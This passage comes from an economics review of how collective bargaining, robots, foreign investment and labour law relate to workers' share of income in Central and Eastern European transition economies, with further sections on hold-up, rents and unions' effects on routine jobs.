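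Petreski and Tanevski also do not measure automation, foreign ownership or the loosening of labour law. They do quote an OECD index of employment protection, which runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores for stricter rules. Serbia scores 1.7 and North Macedonia and Albania 2.14, while Russia scores 3.06, Czechia 3.26 and Kazakhstan 3.32. If looser labour law caused the reversal, the effect should be stronger in Serbia than in Czechia. Petreski and Tanevski could have tested this by adding the index to their regressions, at least for the countries that have a score.

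The regressions also hold capital and productivity constant, though automation would normally change both. A car plant that replaces workers with robots should have more capital for each unit of output, and probably higher productivity. Most of the effect of automation should therefore appear in the coefficients on capital and productivity. The bargaining coefficient mainly reflects other things, unless those two controls are badly measured or automation changes who does each task without much new investment.

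The study probably measures both the capital-output ratio and total factor productivity badly. It uses annual investment divided by output in place of the capital-output ratio. Suppose an old steelworks has machinery worth 200, produces 100 a year and invests 5, while a growing workshop has machinery worth 50, produces 100 and invests 20. The steelworks has four times as much capital per unit of output, but by the study's measure it has a quarter as much. The study also calculates total factor productivity from these investment figures, so that measure has the same flaw.

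This makes it harder to dismiss the right-to-manage explanation, in which unions bargain only over wages and firms respond by using more capital. Petreski and Tanevski consider it less plausible because the change would appear in the coefficient on capital, not the one on bargaining. That would be true if they had measured capital well, but they used investment as a substitute, so some of the effect could appear in the bargaining coefficient.

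Two of their other findings fit this explanation. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between 1.16 and 1.23 in transition economies, which is above one. They also report that new labour codes in the 1990s let unions negotiate wages with individual enterprises. The right-to-manage model probably fits this kind of bargaining better than it fits national bargaining.

But substitution on this scale is unlikely to explain the whole result. At an elasticity of 1.2, a 10% wage rise reduces the labour share by about 2%. To produce the fixed-effects estimates, 10% more coverage would have to raise wages by more than 4%, and 10% higher density would have to raise them by about 24%. The elasticity estimates also depend on the flawed capital measure, and they are almost as high for the full sample, where stronger bargaining goes with a higher labour share.

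### Did the labour share fall?

The study found only that, in 2020, labour shares were lower in the transition economies with stronger bargaining. It did not find that shares fell as workers gained bargaining power, though the word "reversal" could suggest this. Petreski and Tanevski write that the labour share rose in most transition economies, from 27.5% in 1990 to 55.6% in 2020 in Bosnia and Herzegovina and from 39.8% to 43.8% in Hungary. Yet when they discuss labour law, they describe stronger legal rights as being followed by a declining labour share.

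Other sources disagree about the trend. *Is the falling wage share in most EU-CEE countries a symptom of the 'race to the bottom'?*, from the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies (wiiw), describes falling wage shares in most of the EU's Central and Eastern European members. It reports that most of them entered the transition with fairly high shares, though Czechia and Slovakia were already down at 44.5% and 42.6% in 1995. Outside the EU, *How firms respond to minimum wage increases* reports that supporters of North Macedonia's large 2017 minimum wage rise pointed to a persistent increase in the profit share since the transition.

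The starting year probably explains some of the disagreement. Statistics from 1990 describe economies that were still largely state-owned, and Bosnia and Herzegovina was not yet independent. Sources may also treat the self-employed differently.

Studies agree more on the level of the labour share. Kónya, Krekó and Oblath (2019), in *Labor shares in the EU*, found that the newer member states in Central and Eastern Europe typically have lower labour shares than other EU countries, both overall and within broad sectors, so the mix of industries can't fully explain the gap. Lower shares within sectors could result from weaker bargaining, higher profits at foreign-owned firms or many other differences, and a low share alone isn't enough to show whether bargaining is a cause.

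### Weak unions and small samples

Another explanation is that the unions with the most members in transition economies were not very powerful. Petreski and Tanevski note that unions under central planning served the ruling party more than the workers. Those that survived could keep many members without becoming effective negotiators. High union density in 2020 might therefore mean that old unions had lost members slowly, not that they could win higher pay.

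Labour law can overstate workers' power in the same way. A country can copy another's rules on good faith and the extension of agreements without unions strong enough to use them. wiiw's *Wage developments in the Western Balkans, Moldova and Ukraine* found collective bargaining in these countries much less developed than in Austria, partly because only a small share of workers are formal employees. High unemployment also weakened workers' position, and wage shares hardly rose even as the labour market improved.

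An earlier study by one of the two authors supports this explanation. Petreski's *Has globalization shrunk manufacturing labor share in transition economies?* (2021) used industry data from 23 transition economies. It measured workers' bargaining power by the skills of people out of work, since workers have less power when employers can easily find suitable replacements. Greater bargaining power went with a higher labour share, but only in high-skill industries in the more advanced transition economies. This suggests that workers there could gain from bargaining when they were hard to replace, though the measure has little to do with unions.

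The negative results could also come from a few unusual countries. Including the results for labour law, the working paper reports 16 interactions between bargaining and transition. Ten are negative and at least marginally significant, and none is positive and significant. These tests all compare overlapping groups of countries, so two or three countries with strong unions on paper and low labour shares for unrelated reasons could affect most of them. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from 16 independent tests, where chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Re-estimating the results with each country left out in turn would show whether a few countries caused the pattern.

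The table sets out what each explanation predicts and what it would mean for unions that negotiate over AI.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Implication for AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Delay caused by automation and looser labour law | The labour share falls or stalls after unions gain power, then rises; the setback is larger where firms automate more or labour law is looser | Workers may have to wait years for a larger share |
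| Bargaining only over wages | Pay rises, firms install more capital per worker and the labour share falls | Limits on how employers use AI may help more than pay rises |
| Weak unions with strong rights on paper | Members earn no more than similar non-members, and employers ignore agreements | An AI clause helps little unless the union can enforce it |
| A few unusual countries | The negative result disappears when those countries are left out | The study gives no reason to expect AI agreements to work differently in transition economies |

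Separating the first two explanations would require data that follow each country over time. The industry data go back to 2000, and Petreski and Tanevski used 2,715 annual observations from them to estimate the effects of capital and productivity. They could not include bargaining in those estimates because the ILO series were too incomplete. Researchers could fill some of the gaps from national records, then track pay, capital per worker and the labour share before and after large changes in bargaining coverage.

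Caballero and Hammour made a simpler comparison for rich countries, plotting the growth of capital per worker between 1970 and 1990 against the severance pay and notice that employers had to give. Capital per worker grew faster where job protection was stronger, with Japan the only clear exception. A similar comparison for transition economies, using bargaining coverage instead of job protection, could show whether firms responded to stronger unions by investing in machines.

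Data on individual firms would help identify the role of multinationals. *Labor share in transition economies* (Petreski, 2023) used surveys of firms by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and found that globalisation had some influence on the labour share. If researchers also knew which firms had union agreements, they could compare foreign and domestic employers in the same industry and country. Differences in national history would then matter much less than in a comparison between Albania and Estonia.

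## Did automation and looser labour law hold back workers' share in transition economies?

There is little evidence that robots or looser labour law held down workers' share of income in transition economies, though foreign investment may have done so in some of them. Robots mostly arrived with new factories and were associated with more jobs. In the 2010s, workers' share of income in Central and Eastern Europe moved closer to Western Europe's even though unions stayed weak. A shortage of workers explains this better than a delayed gain from collective bargaining.

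In Petreski and Tanevski's account, governments loosened labour law to attract foreign companies, which then automated production and kept most of the gains. Other researchers have tested parts of this account, but they have mostly studied jobs and contracts rather than the labour share.

### Foreign firms and trade

Petreski's earlier study of globalisation comes closest to a direct test. It follows manufacturing industries in 23 transition economies from 2000 to 2015. Wages fell slightly as a share of manufacturing output, from 15.6% to 15%. These percentages are low because output, unlike value added, includes the cost of materials and parts.

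An increase in foreign investment of one percentage point of GDP was associated with a labour share about 0.04 percentage points lower. The share adjusts slowly, so the long-run effect would be about 0.1 points. Foreign investment in these countries grew from 0.4% of GDP in the early 1990s to more than 5% before the 2008 financial crisis. A lasting increase of five points would eventually lower the labour share by half a point, which is close to the whole decline between 2000 and 2015.

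Petreski concludes that globalisation hurt workers mainly in low-skill industries, such as food, textiles and clothing. Workers in high-skill industries, such as chemicals, machinery and cars, largely kept their share. The estimates for foreign investment don't show such a clear division.

| Industries | Change in labour share per point of GDP in foreign investment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
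| All | −0.041 | 0.019 |
| Low-skill | −0.039 | 0.019 |
| High-skill | −0.033 | 0.033 |

The estimated effect is almost as large in high-skill industries but much less precise. When Petreski also separated richer from poorer countries, none of the four estimates for foreign investment was statistically significant.

The results for total investment, domestic and foreign, fit the automation explanation even less well. More investment was associated with a lower labour share in low-skill industries in the poorer countries, but with a higher one in both types of industry in the richer countries. The richer group includes Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary, where robots spread quickly. If machines were holding back workers' share, that share should have fallen there too.

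The study also does not show that scarce skills helped workers bargain. It measures bargaining power by the mix of skilled jobs and the number of people without work. Greater bargaining power is associated with a lower labour share in every estimate, but only the estimate for high-skill industries in richer countries is even marginally significant.

Dividing wages by output may also exaggerate the effect of foreign firms. Suppose a factory buys parts for 100, adds value of 100 and pays its workers 50. Wages are 25% of output and 50% of value added. A foreign owner then turns it into an assembly plant that buys parts for 300 and still adds value of 100. Wages fall to 12.5% of output, although workers still receive half of the value added. Many foreign manufacturers in the region assemble imported parts, so changes like this may explain some of the measured loss.

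### Robots and jobs

Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had virtually no industrial robots in 2004, but the number per worker then grew by about 25% a year until 2017. If robots displaced workers, routine jobs should have disappeared fastest in the industries that adopted the most robots.

de Vries, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs*, looked for this pattern in 19 industries across 37 countries between 2005 and 2015. They measured the share of employment in routine occupations, whose tasks follow well-defined procedures. The table uses their estimates to compare an industry with typical growth in robot use with one that adopted no robots. Their second method uses the share of an industry's tasks that robots can perform to isolate adoption driven by technology.

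| Method | Change in routine job share, high-income countries | Change in routine job share, emerging and transition economies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | −2.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Adoption driven by technology | −7.8 points | −1.0 point |

De Vries and colleagues found no statistically significant effect when they looked only at emerging and transition economies. They suggest that firms gain less by replacing workers where wages are low. These economies include China, so the result doesn't describe Central and Eastern Europe alone. Robots had no significant effect on total employment in the full sample.

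Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*, studied how people moved between work and unemployment in 16 countries from 1998 to 2017, including five in the east (Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia). To reduce bias from booming industries buying more robots, they predicted each industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in other European countries.

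They found that robots made jobs more secure, especially where labour costs were low or average. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced a worker's chance of becoming unemployed within a year by 0.12 percentage points in Slovenia, 0.07 in Czechia and Hungary, and 0.03 in Germany. The average chance across the sample was about 4%.

Bachmann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if robot use had stayed at its 2004 level. Employment in 2017 would have been lower by 1.1% of the working-age population in Hungary and Slovenia and by 2.7% in Czechia, with a smaller effect in Poland. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the employment gains to foreign investment, because robots in the east typically came with new plants that joined international supply chains, while Western European firms more often installed them in existing factories.

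These estimates may be too favourable. The study leaves out people who stopped looking for work, so it would miss a factory worker who lost a job to a robot and retired early. It also measures robot exposure by new occupation for people who found work, but by old occupation for those who stayed unemployed. If growing industries used more robots, robots would seem to help people find work even if they didn't.

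Robots can also create jobs while lowering the labour share. Suppose a country's existing firms have value added of 100 and a payroll of 50. A foreign company opens a highly automated plant with value added of 50 and a payroll of 15. Total payroll rises to 65, but the labour share falls from 50% to 43%. So although the employment studies make it unlikely that robots displaced many workers in the east, they can't rule out that new plants held down the labour share.

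### Temporary jobs and labour law

Automation could also weaken workers' position without reducing employment, if employers offered them less secure jobs. *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment* (Lewandowski and Szymczak, 2024) studies this in 13 EU countries, including Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, between 2006 and 2018. It counts a job as atypical if the worker wanted a permanent contract, full-time work or more hours but couldn't get them.

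On average, 10.7% of workers held such jobs in 2006, and the share had risen by about two percentage points by 2018. Lewandowski and Szymczak compared groups of workers by age, sex and education, and estimated that robots raised the share by 1.21 percentage points on average. The clearest effect was on fixed-term contracts. Software and databases had no significant effect, which matters for any comparison with AI.

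Robots had less effect on groups with higher union density. The main estimates imply that the effect disappears when about 21% of a group's workers belong to a union. The table applies these estimates to each eastern country's average union density, as measured by a European survey.

| Country | Union density | Effect of robots, compared with no union members |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.8% | 72% |
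| Estonia | 6.6% | 68% |
| Czechia | 7.1% | 66% |
| Hungary | 7.2% | 66% |
| Romania | 15.9% | 24% |

So unions in the first four countries were too small to offset more than about a third of the effect. But the evidence that unions helped at all is fragile, because it loses statistical significance if either Sweden or Romania is left out.

The strictness of employment protection law did not significantly change the effect of robots. This is evidence against the idea that automation did more damage where labour law was looser, though the test excluded Romania for lack of data. The test also provides little evidence about reforms before 2006, and Petreski reports that the region's more comprehensive loosening of labour law took place in the 2000s.

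Robots could explain only a small part of the change in atypical work. Its share fell in most of the eastern countries, most of all in Lithuania and Hungary, but Lewandowski and Szymczak attribute only about 4% of the variation between countries to automation. The largest national effects are one to two percentage points in their summary but just over 0.6 in their detailed results. The smaller figure also includes the effect of software, which may account for some of the difference. Neither figure covers workers whose employers wrongly classify them as self-employed, because the survey can't identify them.

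### Romania's two reforms

Romania dismantled most of its bargaining system in 2011 and partly restored it in 2022, so researchers can compare the country before and after each change. *Working life country profile for Romania*, from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes both reforms.

Until 2011, national agreements set minimum terms that lower-level agreements had to respect. The 2011 law abolished national bargaining and made sectoral agreements very hard to reach. An agreement counted as sectoral only if the employers' organisations that signed it represented firms employing more than half of the sector's workers. Workers in firms with fewer than 15 employees could not form a union. Negotiators concluded eight sectoral agreements in 2010, but only a few between 2012 and 2022.

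The second law took effect on 25 December 2022. According to *New Rules on Social Dialogue* (2023), by the law firm bpv Grigorescu Stefanica, it made bargaining compulsory in sectors and in firms with at least ten employees. It also allowed national agreements again, although they can't set the national minimum wage. Employers have to negotiate but don't have to reach an agreement, and talks are limited to 45 days. A commentary in Social Europe's *Collective bargaining* called the law a template for the rest of the EU.

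Sources differ on how far the first reform reduced bargaining coverage. The table combines the figures Eurofound lists with a later one from the European Commission's *data and information transmitted by Member States on minimum wage protection* (2026).

| Source of estimate | Before the 2011 reform | Between the reforms | After the 2022 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound | Almost 100% (2010) | 35% (2013), 32% (2020) | |
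| Structure of Earnings Survey | 97% (2010) | 95% (2014), 94% (2018) | |
| European Company Survey | | 78% (2013), 48% (2019) | |
| OECD and AIAS | | 15% (2017) | |
| Romanian government, reported to the Commission | | | 28.0% (2023) |

Eurofound's own estimates fit the legal history best. The two surveys leave out the smallest firms, but this can't explain why one of them shows almost no change after national bargaining was abolished. Between 2010 and 2020 the number of company agreements more than doubled, from 7,718 to 16,600, but coverage fell by about two thirds on Eurofound's figures, so the company agreements evidently did not make up for the loss of a national agreement that had covered nearly everyone.

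Collective bargaining coverage has not clearly recovered. The Commission reports that it rose between 2021 and 2023 and partly attributes the rise to institutional changes, but the 2023 figure is below Eurofound's estimate for 2020. The two figures are probably based on different methods.

The disagreement also affects comparisons between countries. A researcher who needed one coverage figure for Romania in the late 2010s could have chosen 15%, which would make it one of the EU's least covered countries, or 94%, which would make it one of the most covered. An error of that size in even a few countries could create or hide a relationship between coverage and the labour share.

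Romania could still be a test of this relationship. If stronger bargaining lowers the labour share in transition economies, the share should have risen when Romania dismantled collective bargaining. Petreski and Tanevski's simplest estimate implies a rise of about a tenth if coverage fell from 100% to 35%. If bargaining normally helps workers, the share should have fallen. The Eurofound and Commission figures measure bargaining rather than the labour share, so they can't show which prediction was right.

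A simple before-and-after comparison would also mislead. The first reform followed the financial crisis, which had already changed wages and profits. Around the time of the second, the government raised the minimum wage by 33.7% between 2021 and 2023, or 8.7% after inflation. Any rise in the labour share after 2022 might therefore be due more to the minimum wage than to the new bargaining rules. A better test would compare Romanian industries that lost most of their bargaining coverage in 2011 with those that lost little.

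### Scarce labour or a deferred gain?

Workers in Central and Eastern Europe eventually gained ground. *GFC and regime shift in Central and Eastern Europe?* (Grodzicki and Możdżeń, 2022) compares the wage share in nine countries with the average for the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. The gap narrowed considerably between 2009 and 2019, while employment rose. The wage share may not have risen in all nine countries, because the gap can also narrow when the average for the other 15 falls.

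A shrinking workforce was one reason wages generally grew faster than productivity. In *How do Economies in EU-CEE Cope with Labour Shortages?* (2021), Astrov, Leitner and colleagues report that the working-age population fell by 1.1% a year in Bulgaria and Romania between 2002 and 2019. Demand for labour rose strongly from about 2015, and Czech unemployment had fallen to 2% by 2019.

The labour share can soon rise even if hourly pay grows only modestly faster than value added per hour. For example, if hourly pay grew by 6% a year and value added per hour by 4%, a labour share of 45% would reach 49.5% in five years, provided both growth rates use the same prices.

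Unions probably did not cause most of this improvement. Grodzicki and Możdżeń say the region has virtually no strong unions and give more credit to export demand and minimum wages. The average minimum wage rose from 34% of the average wage in 2008 to nearly 42% in 2019. Collective bargaining coverage was only 11.6% in Poland, 14.8% in Hungary and 16.2% in Bulgaria in 2023, according to the European Commission.

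Robots kept spreading during the labour shortages. Astrov and colleagues found that capital per worker grew faster where demand for labour was higher, and concluded that machines mostly complemented workers. Employers may therefore have bought robots because they couldn't find enough staff. If so, workers would tend to be in a stronger position in industries with more robots, which is the opposite of what the deferred-gain explanation assumes.

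A scarcity of workers didn't always help those who remained, though. Petreski found that emigration was associated with a lower labour share in low-skill industries, and suggested that the loss of skilled people had weakened those who stayed. His data end in 2015, just as labour shortages became severe. Emigration may do little for remaining workers when unemployment is high, but help them much more when employers are already struggling to hire.

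Foreign investment could still have benefited workers later. Before a carmaker chooses a site, governments compete to offer it cheap labour and loose rules. Once it has built a plant and trained suppliers, leaving becomes expensive, and its workers can demand more. Grodzicki and Możdżeń argue that large stocks of foreign investment strengthened the region in this way. Astrov and colleagues examine strikes at Volkswagen's plant in Bratislava and Audi's in Hungary, which show that workers at multinationals did sometimes confront their employers.

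But a deferred gain should last after labour stops being scarce, and Grodzicki and Możdżeń's results suggest that this one might not. In the cycle they model, high employment raises wages, higher wages reduce profits and competitiveness, and employment then falls until wage growth slows. They found no significant change in the levels around which employment and the wage share fluctuate. They think stronger exports offset the effect of more flexible labour markets, so looser labour law may have hurt workers even though neither level fell significantly.

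Both studies' evidence on these gains ends in 2019, before the pandemic and the high inflation that followed. In Czechia, the minimum wage lost 11.4% of its purchasing power between 2021 and 2023, and the median wage grew more slowly than the minimum wage, according to the Commission's figures. The typical Czech worker's real pay therefore fell by more than a tenth only a few years after the country had reached practically full employment. The labour share need not have fallen as far, because much of the inflation may have come from imported energy, which raised living costs without raising the value added of Czech firms.

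Comparing similar firms with and without union agreements could help separate the effect of bargaining from that of a worker shortage. Both face the same shortage, so the shortage alone should raise the labour share in both. If the labour share rose more in the unionised firms, and stayed higher when hiring became easier, bargaining would be the more likely cause.

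## Do strong unions speed up automation or soften its effects?

Strong unions may both speed up automation and soften its effects. In industries that need heavy, specialised investment, employers tend to install more robots where workers have more power. Unions also support the pay of people in routine jobs, but those jobs disappear faster, and young workers lose out on many of the remaining openings. Most of this evidence is correlational, and nearly all of it concerns industrial robots, which cost an employer far more upfront than a subscription to AI software.

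### How hold-up can lead to automation

Once an employer has paid for specialised equipment, workers can claim part of the return on it by threatening not to operate it, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a carmaker plans to spend 60 on presses that stamp the body panels of a single model. With workers to run them, the presses will bring in 100. Before the purchase, the carmaker can walk away, so the two sides can bargain over only the surplus of 40. After the purchase, if nobody else wants the presses, the 60 is gone whether or not the plant makes any cars. A strike would then cost the carmaker the full 100, so the workers can bargain over all of it.

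Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, expresses this as a formula:

pay = β × (revenue − the capital cost that the firm could recover)

Here β is the fraction that workers can win, and the formula ignores what they could earn elsewhere. The table applies the formula to the carmaker.

| | Workers, if the presses keep their value | Owners, if the presses keep their value | Workers, if the presses have no resale value | Owners, if the presses have no resale value |
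|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 12 | 28 | 30 | 10 |
| β = 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 50 | −10 |

A carmaker that foresees a loss of 10 won't buy the presses, so hold-up normally discourages investment. A contract that fixed pay for the life of the presses would solve the problem, but most agreements expire long before the equipment wears out.

Suppose the carmaker could also use robots to do all the work for 95, leaving the owners 5. With β at 0.3, the owners would still rather employ people, because they keep at least 10. With β at 0.5 and presses that have no resale value, they would choose robots, so the increase in workers' bargaining power would cut the labour share from 30% to zero. If the presses kept their value, the owners would employ people in both cases. The theory therefore predicts that bargaining power will increase automation most in industries with large sunk costs, which firms can't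 recover.

### Do countries with stronger labour rights use more robots?

Presidente tested this prediction on 18 industries in 35 OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. To measure sunk costs, he looked at how much second-hand equipment each American industry bought in 1994. Builders buy a lot of it, because cranes and trucks are useful to many firms, while carmakers and chemical companies buy little and so count as having high sunk costs. He then asked whether the gap in robot purchases between industries with high and average sunk costs was wider in countries with stronger labour institutions.

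The table shows how much wider the gap was at the top of each scale than at the bottom. For example, the figure for bargaining coverage compares a country where agreements cover everyone with one where they cover nobody.

| Measure of workers' power | Extra robots per 1,000 workers each year | Total investment per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rights in the constitution | 0.23 | About a quarter lower |
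| Strength of employee representation | 0.40 | About a quarter lower |
| Bargaining coverage | 0.27 | No clear difference |
| Union density | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These are large effects, since the average industry installed only 0.47 robots per 1,000 workers a year. But few countries are at opposite ends of a scale. An increase in bargaining coverage from 20% to 80% would be associated with about 0.16 extra robots per 1,000 workers a year. Only the result for employee representation is significant at the 5% level, and the estimate for union density is slightly negative.

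In countries with strong labour rights, firms seem to have bought more machines that replace workers and fewer that require them. This contrast between robots and total investment is the best evidence for hold-up. More modern industries would not explain it, because they should raise total investment as well as the number of robots.

But the result may depend heavily on one industry, carmaking, which has some of the highest sunk costs and uses almost half of all robots in the OECD. Carmakers' use of robots ranges from 5 per 1,000 employees in Ireland to 40 in the Netherlands and about 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. Bargaining coverage is close to 100% in France but well below 20% in Japan, so heavy automation does not require strong unions.

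In a simpler comparison of 53 countries, Presidente found that labour institutions explained up to 34% of the variation in robot adoption, about as much as demographic trends did. Countries and industries with more strikes before 1995 adopted more robots afterwards. So did countries with a higher labour share in 1994, even after he allowed for economic and demographic differences. This suggests that a high labour share may encourage automation. Presidente doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect, because firms could differ in other ways that don't show up in national and industry averages.

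### Automation of jobs that pay rents

Employers may also automate to avoid high pay, even when they have no sunk investment for workers to exploit. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay rents, meaning pay above what the same workers could earn elsewhere. Sources of rents include unions, licensing rules and employers who pay extra to motivate their staff.

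Suppose a job pays 135, and the worker could earn 100 elsewhere, producing output worth 100. A machine can do the job for 120. If the employer buys it, the employer saves 15 and the worker loses 35. The difference of 20 is a loss to the economy, because a machine costing 120 frees labour worth only 100. If the job had paid 100, the employer would not have bought the machine.

Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups to automation. Lower demand for the affected workers accounted for 42 percentage points of this, and the loss of rents, the extra pay those jobs had offered, accounted for the other 10. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but inefficiently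 replacing workers in high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that workers lost rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most for better-paid workers, those between the 70th and 95th percentiles. These groups also moved away from jobs that people seldom quit and from jobs whose loss usually leads to a large pay cut, both signs that a job pays rents.

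Specialised skills could produce some of the same signs as rents. A machinist whose skills are of little use to other employers rarely quits and loses a lot if dismissed, even if the job pays no rent. To the extent that the estimates include the effects of such skills, they overstate both the lost rents and the waste.

Stansbury and Summers attribute the loss of rents to a decline in workers' power, but automation could have caused part of it.

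Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the rents as fixed, so employers can respond only by changing which workers or machines they use. They note an exception for efficient bargaining, in which the two sides negotiate employment as well as pay. In the example, both sides could gain by keeping the job at a wage of 110. The employer would save 25 instead of 15, and the worker would earn 10 more than elsewhere. A union that negotiates over technology could make such a deal before the employer buys the machine, although its members would have to accept a pay cut.

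### Dismissal law and workers' representatives

Other research suggests that strong legal protection can slow automation. In *Robots and Labor Regulation*, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) compared robot adoption in 19 countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that industries adopted fewer robots where the law made dismissals harder. They suggest that firms invest less in robots, as in any other equipment, when they can't easily cut staff in a downturn.

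The negative relationship was weaker in industries that used a lot of capital, where workers have more opportunity for hold-up. This can be reconciled with Presidente's result, because his main method compares industries within a country and so can't detect an effect that raises or lowers robot adoption in all of them. Strict dismissal law could reduce the total number of robots while shifting more of them towards industries such as carmaking. Both patterns appeared only for rules that limit an employer's freedom to dismiss workers, not for procedural rules.

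Workers' representatives may even help employers introduce robots. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots, and more likely to use AI software to analyse data. The AI finding makes the study some of the most direct evidence on AI.

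Belloc and colleagues found little sign that conflict explained the link between workplace representatives and robot use. Neither past strikes nor influence over dismissals accounted for it, and it was concentrated in countries with centralised wage bargaining, where representatives have less influence on pay. The link largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for representatives' influence over training, work organisation and working hours. They suggest that representatives help staff learn new skills and redesign jobs, which reduces resistance to the robots and makes the robots more useful.

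Robots could also increase the influence of worker representatives, rather than the reverse. An employer that has just bought robots has more to discuss with its staff about training and job design, which may give representatives a larger role. Belloc and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of representation by using the fact that it is more common in firms covered by wage agreements negotiated above company level. But those agreements may also raise pay, which would give firms a separate reason to automate. The researchers call their results exploratory.

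Even so, the survey suggests that not every robot in a unionised plant is a response to union power. Some unions want machines to take over dangerous or exhausting work. But the survey doesn't show how employers and workers divided any productivity gains.

### Higher pay, fewer routine jobs

Unions can also affect what happens to workers after automation begins. In *Automation, occupational earnings trends, and the moderating role of organized labor*, Parolin (2021) studied 3.3 million American workers between 1983 and 2017. He compared routine occupations, such as machine operators and office clerks, in states and industries with different levels of union coverage. Where coverage was higher, pay in routine occupations held up better, but their share of employment fell faster.

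Parolin estimates that if union coverage had stayed at its 1983 level, routine workers might not have fallen behind in pay at all, but the shift away from routine work might have been 21% larger. For example, a 10-point fall in the average routine content of American jobs would have been a fall of about 12 points.

The right-to-manage model predicts this trade-off when a union raises pay and the employer decides how many people to hire. If a union keeps routine pay 10% higher than it would otherwise be, and employers respond by employing 5% fewer routine workers, total pay for routine work is still 4.5% higher. If they employ 15% fewer, it is 6.5% lower. Parolin's results show both higher pay and fewer jobs, but the effect on the labour share also depends on what happened to value added and to everyone else's pay.

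*Automation and occupational wage trends* (2019), an earlier comparison of 15 OECD countries and the American states, found a similar pattern. When national bargaining coverage declined, routine occupations lost coverage faster than others and their relative pay grew more slowly. The loss of union contracts may therefore have caused some of the fall in routine workers' pay that economists attribute to computers. The two causes are hard to separate because computers may also have weakened the unions.

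### Who gets the remaining jobs?

*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) examines who worked in industry (manufacturing, mining and utilities) as robots spread through 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. It groups people by age, sex and education, and compares countries with high and low union density.

The table uses their estimates to show what happened when a country added one robot per 1,000 workers. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the proportion of an age group's workforce employed in industry.

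| Union density | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 30% | −0.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| 50% | −1.8 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

In countries with weak unions, robots were associated with more industrial employment at every age. In countries with strong unions, industrial employment held steady among older workers but fell among young people. People with little education also did worse where unions were strong, and graduates did better, although these differences are estimated less precisely.

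One explanation is that unions protect their current members, so employers reduce their workforce by hiring fewer people. Haapanala and colleagues cite German research by Dauth and others, which found that manufacturing workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their employer in regions with stronger unions. The same research suggests that some young people responded by staying in education longer, which may have left them better off than a factory job would have.

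The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. On average, one extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 2.3 percentage point fall in unemployment, or 23 fewer unemployed people for each robot. A robot is unlikely to create that many jobs. Firms probably buy more robots when business is good and unemployment is already falling, and the study's control for economic growth may not fully account for this.

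Unemployment fell less in countries with strong unions, but it was also lower there to begin with. For people with little education, the highest unemployment rate the study predicts in strongly unionised countries is about the same as the lowest it predicts elsewhere. The unemployment results were no longer significant when Haapanala and colleagues predicted each country's robot use from that of six similar countries to reduce bias. The most robust finding was the loss of industrial jobs among young and less educated workers.

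Haapanala and colleagues count French unions as weak because they mainly measure union strength by density, not coverage. Their results were slightly weaker when they used a broader index that included the structure of bargaining. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) uses both density and coverage to examine unions' role, with data on 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries from 2006 to 2018. Separating density from coverage matters because a union may protect its members' jobs, while a national agreement also sets pay for people who have just been hired.

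### How robots reduce union membership

Automation can weaken unions even if no worker decides to leave one. Suppose a region has 300 factory workers, half of them in a union, and 700 service workers, a tenth of them in a union. The region's union density is 22%. If robots lead 60 people to move from factories to services, and density within each industry stays the same, the region's density falls to 19.6%.

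In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries had no regional data on union membership, so the researchers estimated it from surveys and censuses. They compared regions that had specialised in different industries before robots became common. To separate the effect of robots from local conditions, they predicted robot use from worldwide advances in computing and how easily robots could do each industry's work.

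Regions with more exposure to robots lost more union members. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) lowered union density by 0.18 of a percentage point, or about a third of a standard deviation. Density in these countries fell by an average of 0.38 points a year. Robots therefore contributed to the decline of unions in the regions most exposed to them, but other causes could also explain much of it.

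Agnolin and colleagues found no clear decline in union density within the industries that adopted robots. They suggest that employers there mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing existing staff, who are more likely to be union members. But their estimate for these industries is imprecise, and the true effect of a typical difference in robot use could be about a percentage point in either direction, much larger than the regional effect.

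The estimated effect on union density was more than twice as large for predicted robot use as for actual robot use. One possible reason is that strong unions encourage employers to automate. Regions with many robots would then also tend to have strong unions, which would hide part of the decline in membership that robots cause. This indirectly supports the hold-up theory, although other local differences could also explain the gap.

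*Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, an IZA World of Labor article by the same researchers, explains why unions have struggled to recruit members as workers move into services. Shops, hotels and care providers are often small, and their staff change jobs frequently. A union that loses 100 members at a car plant may have to organise dozens of workplaces to replace them.

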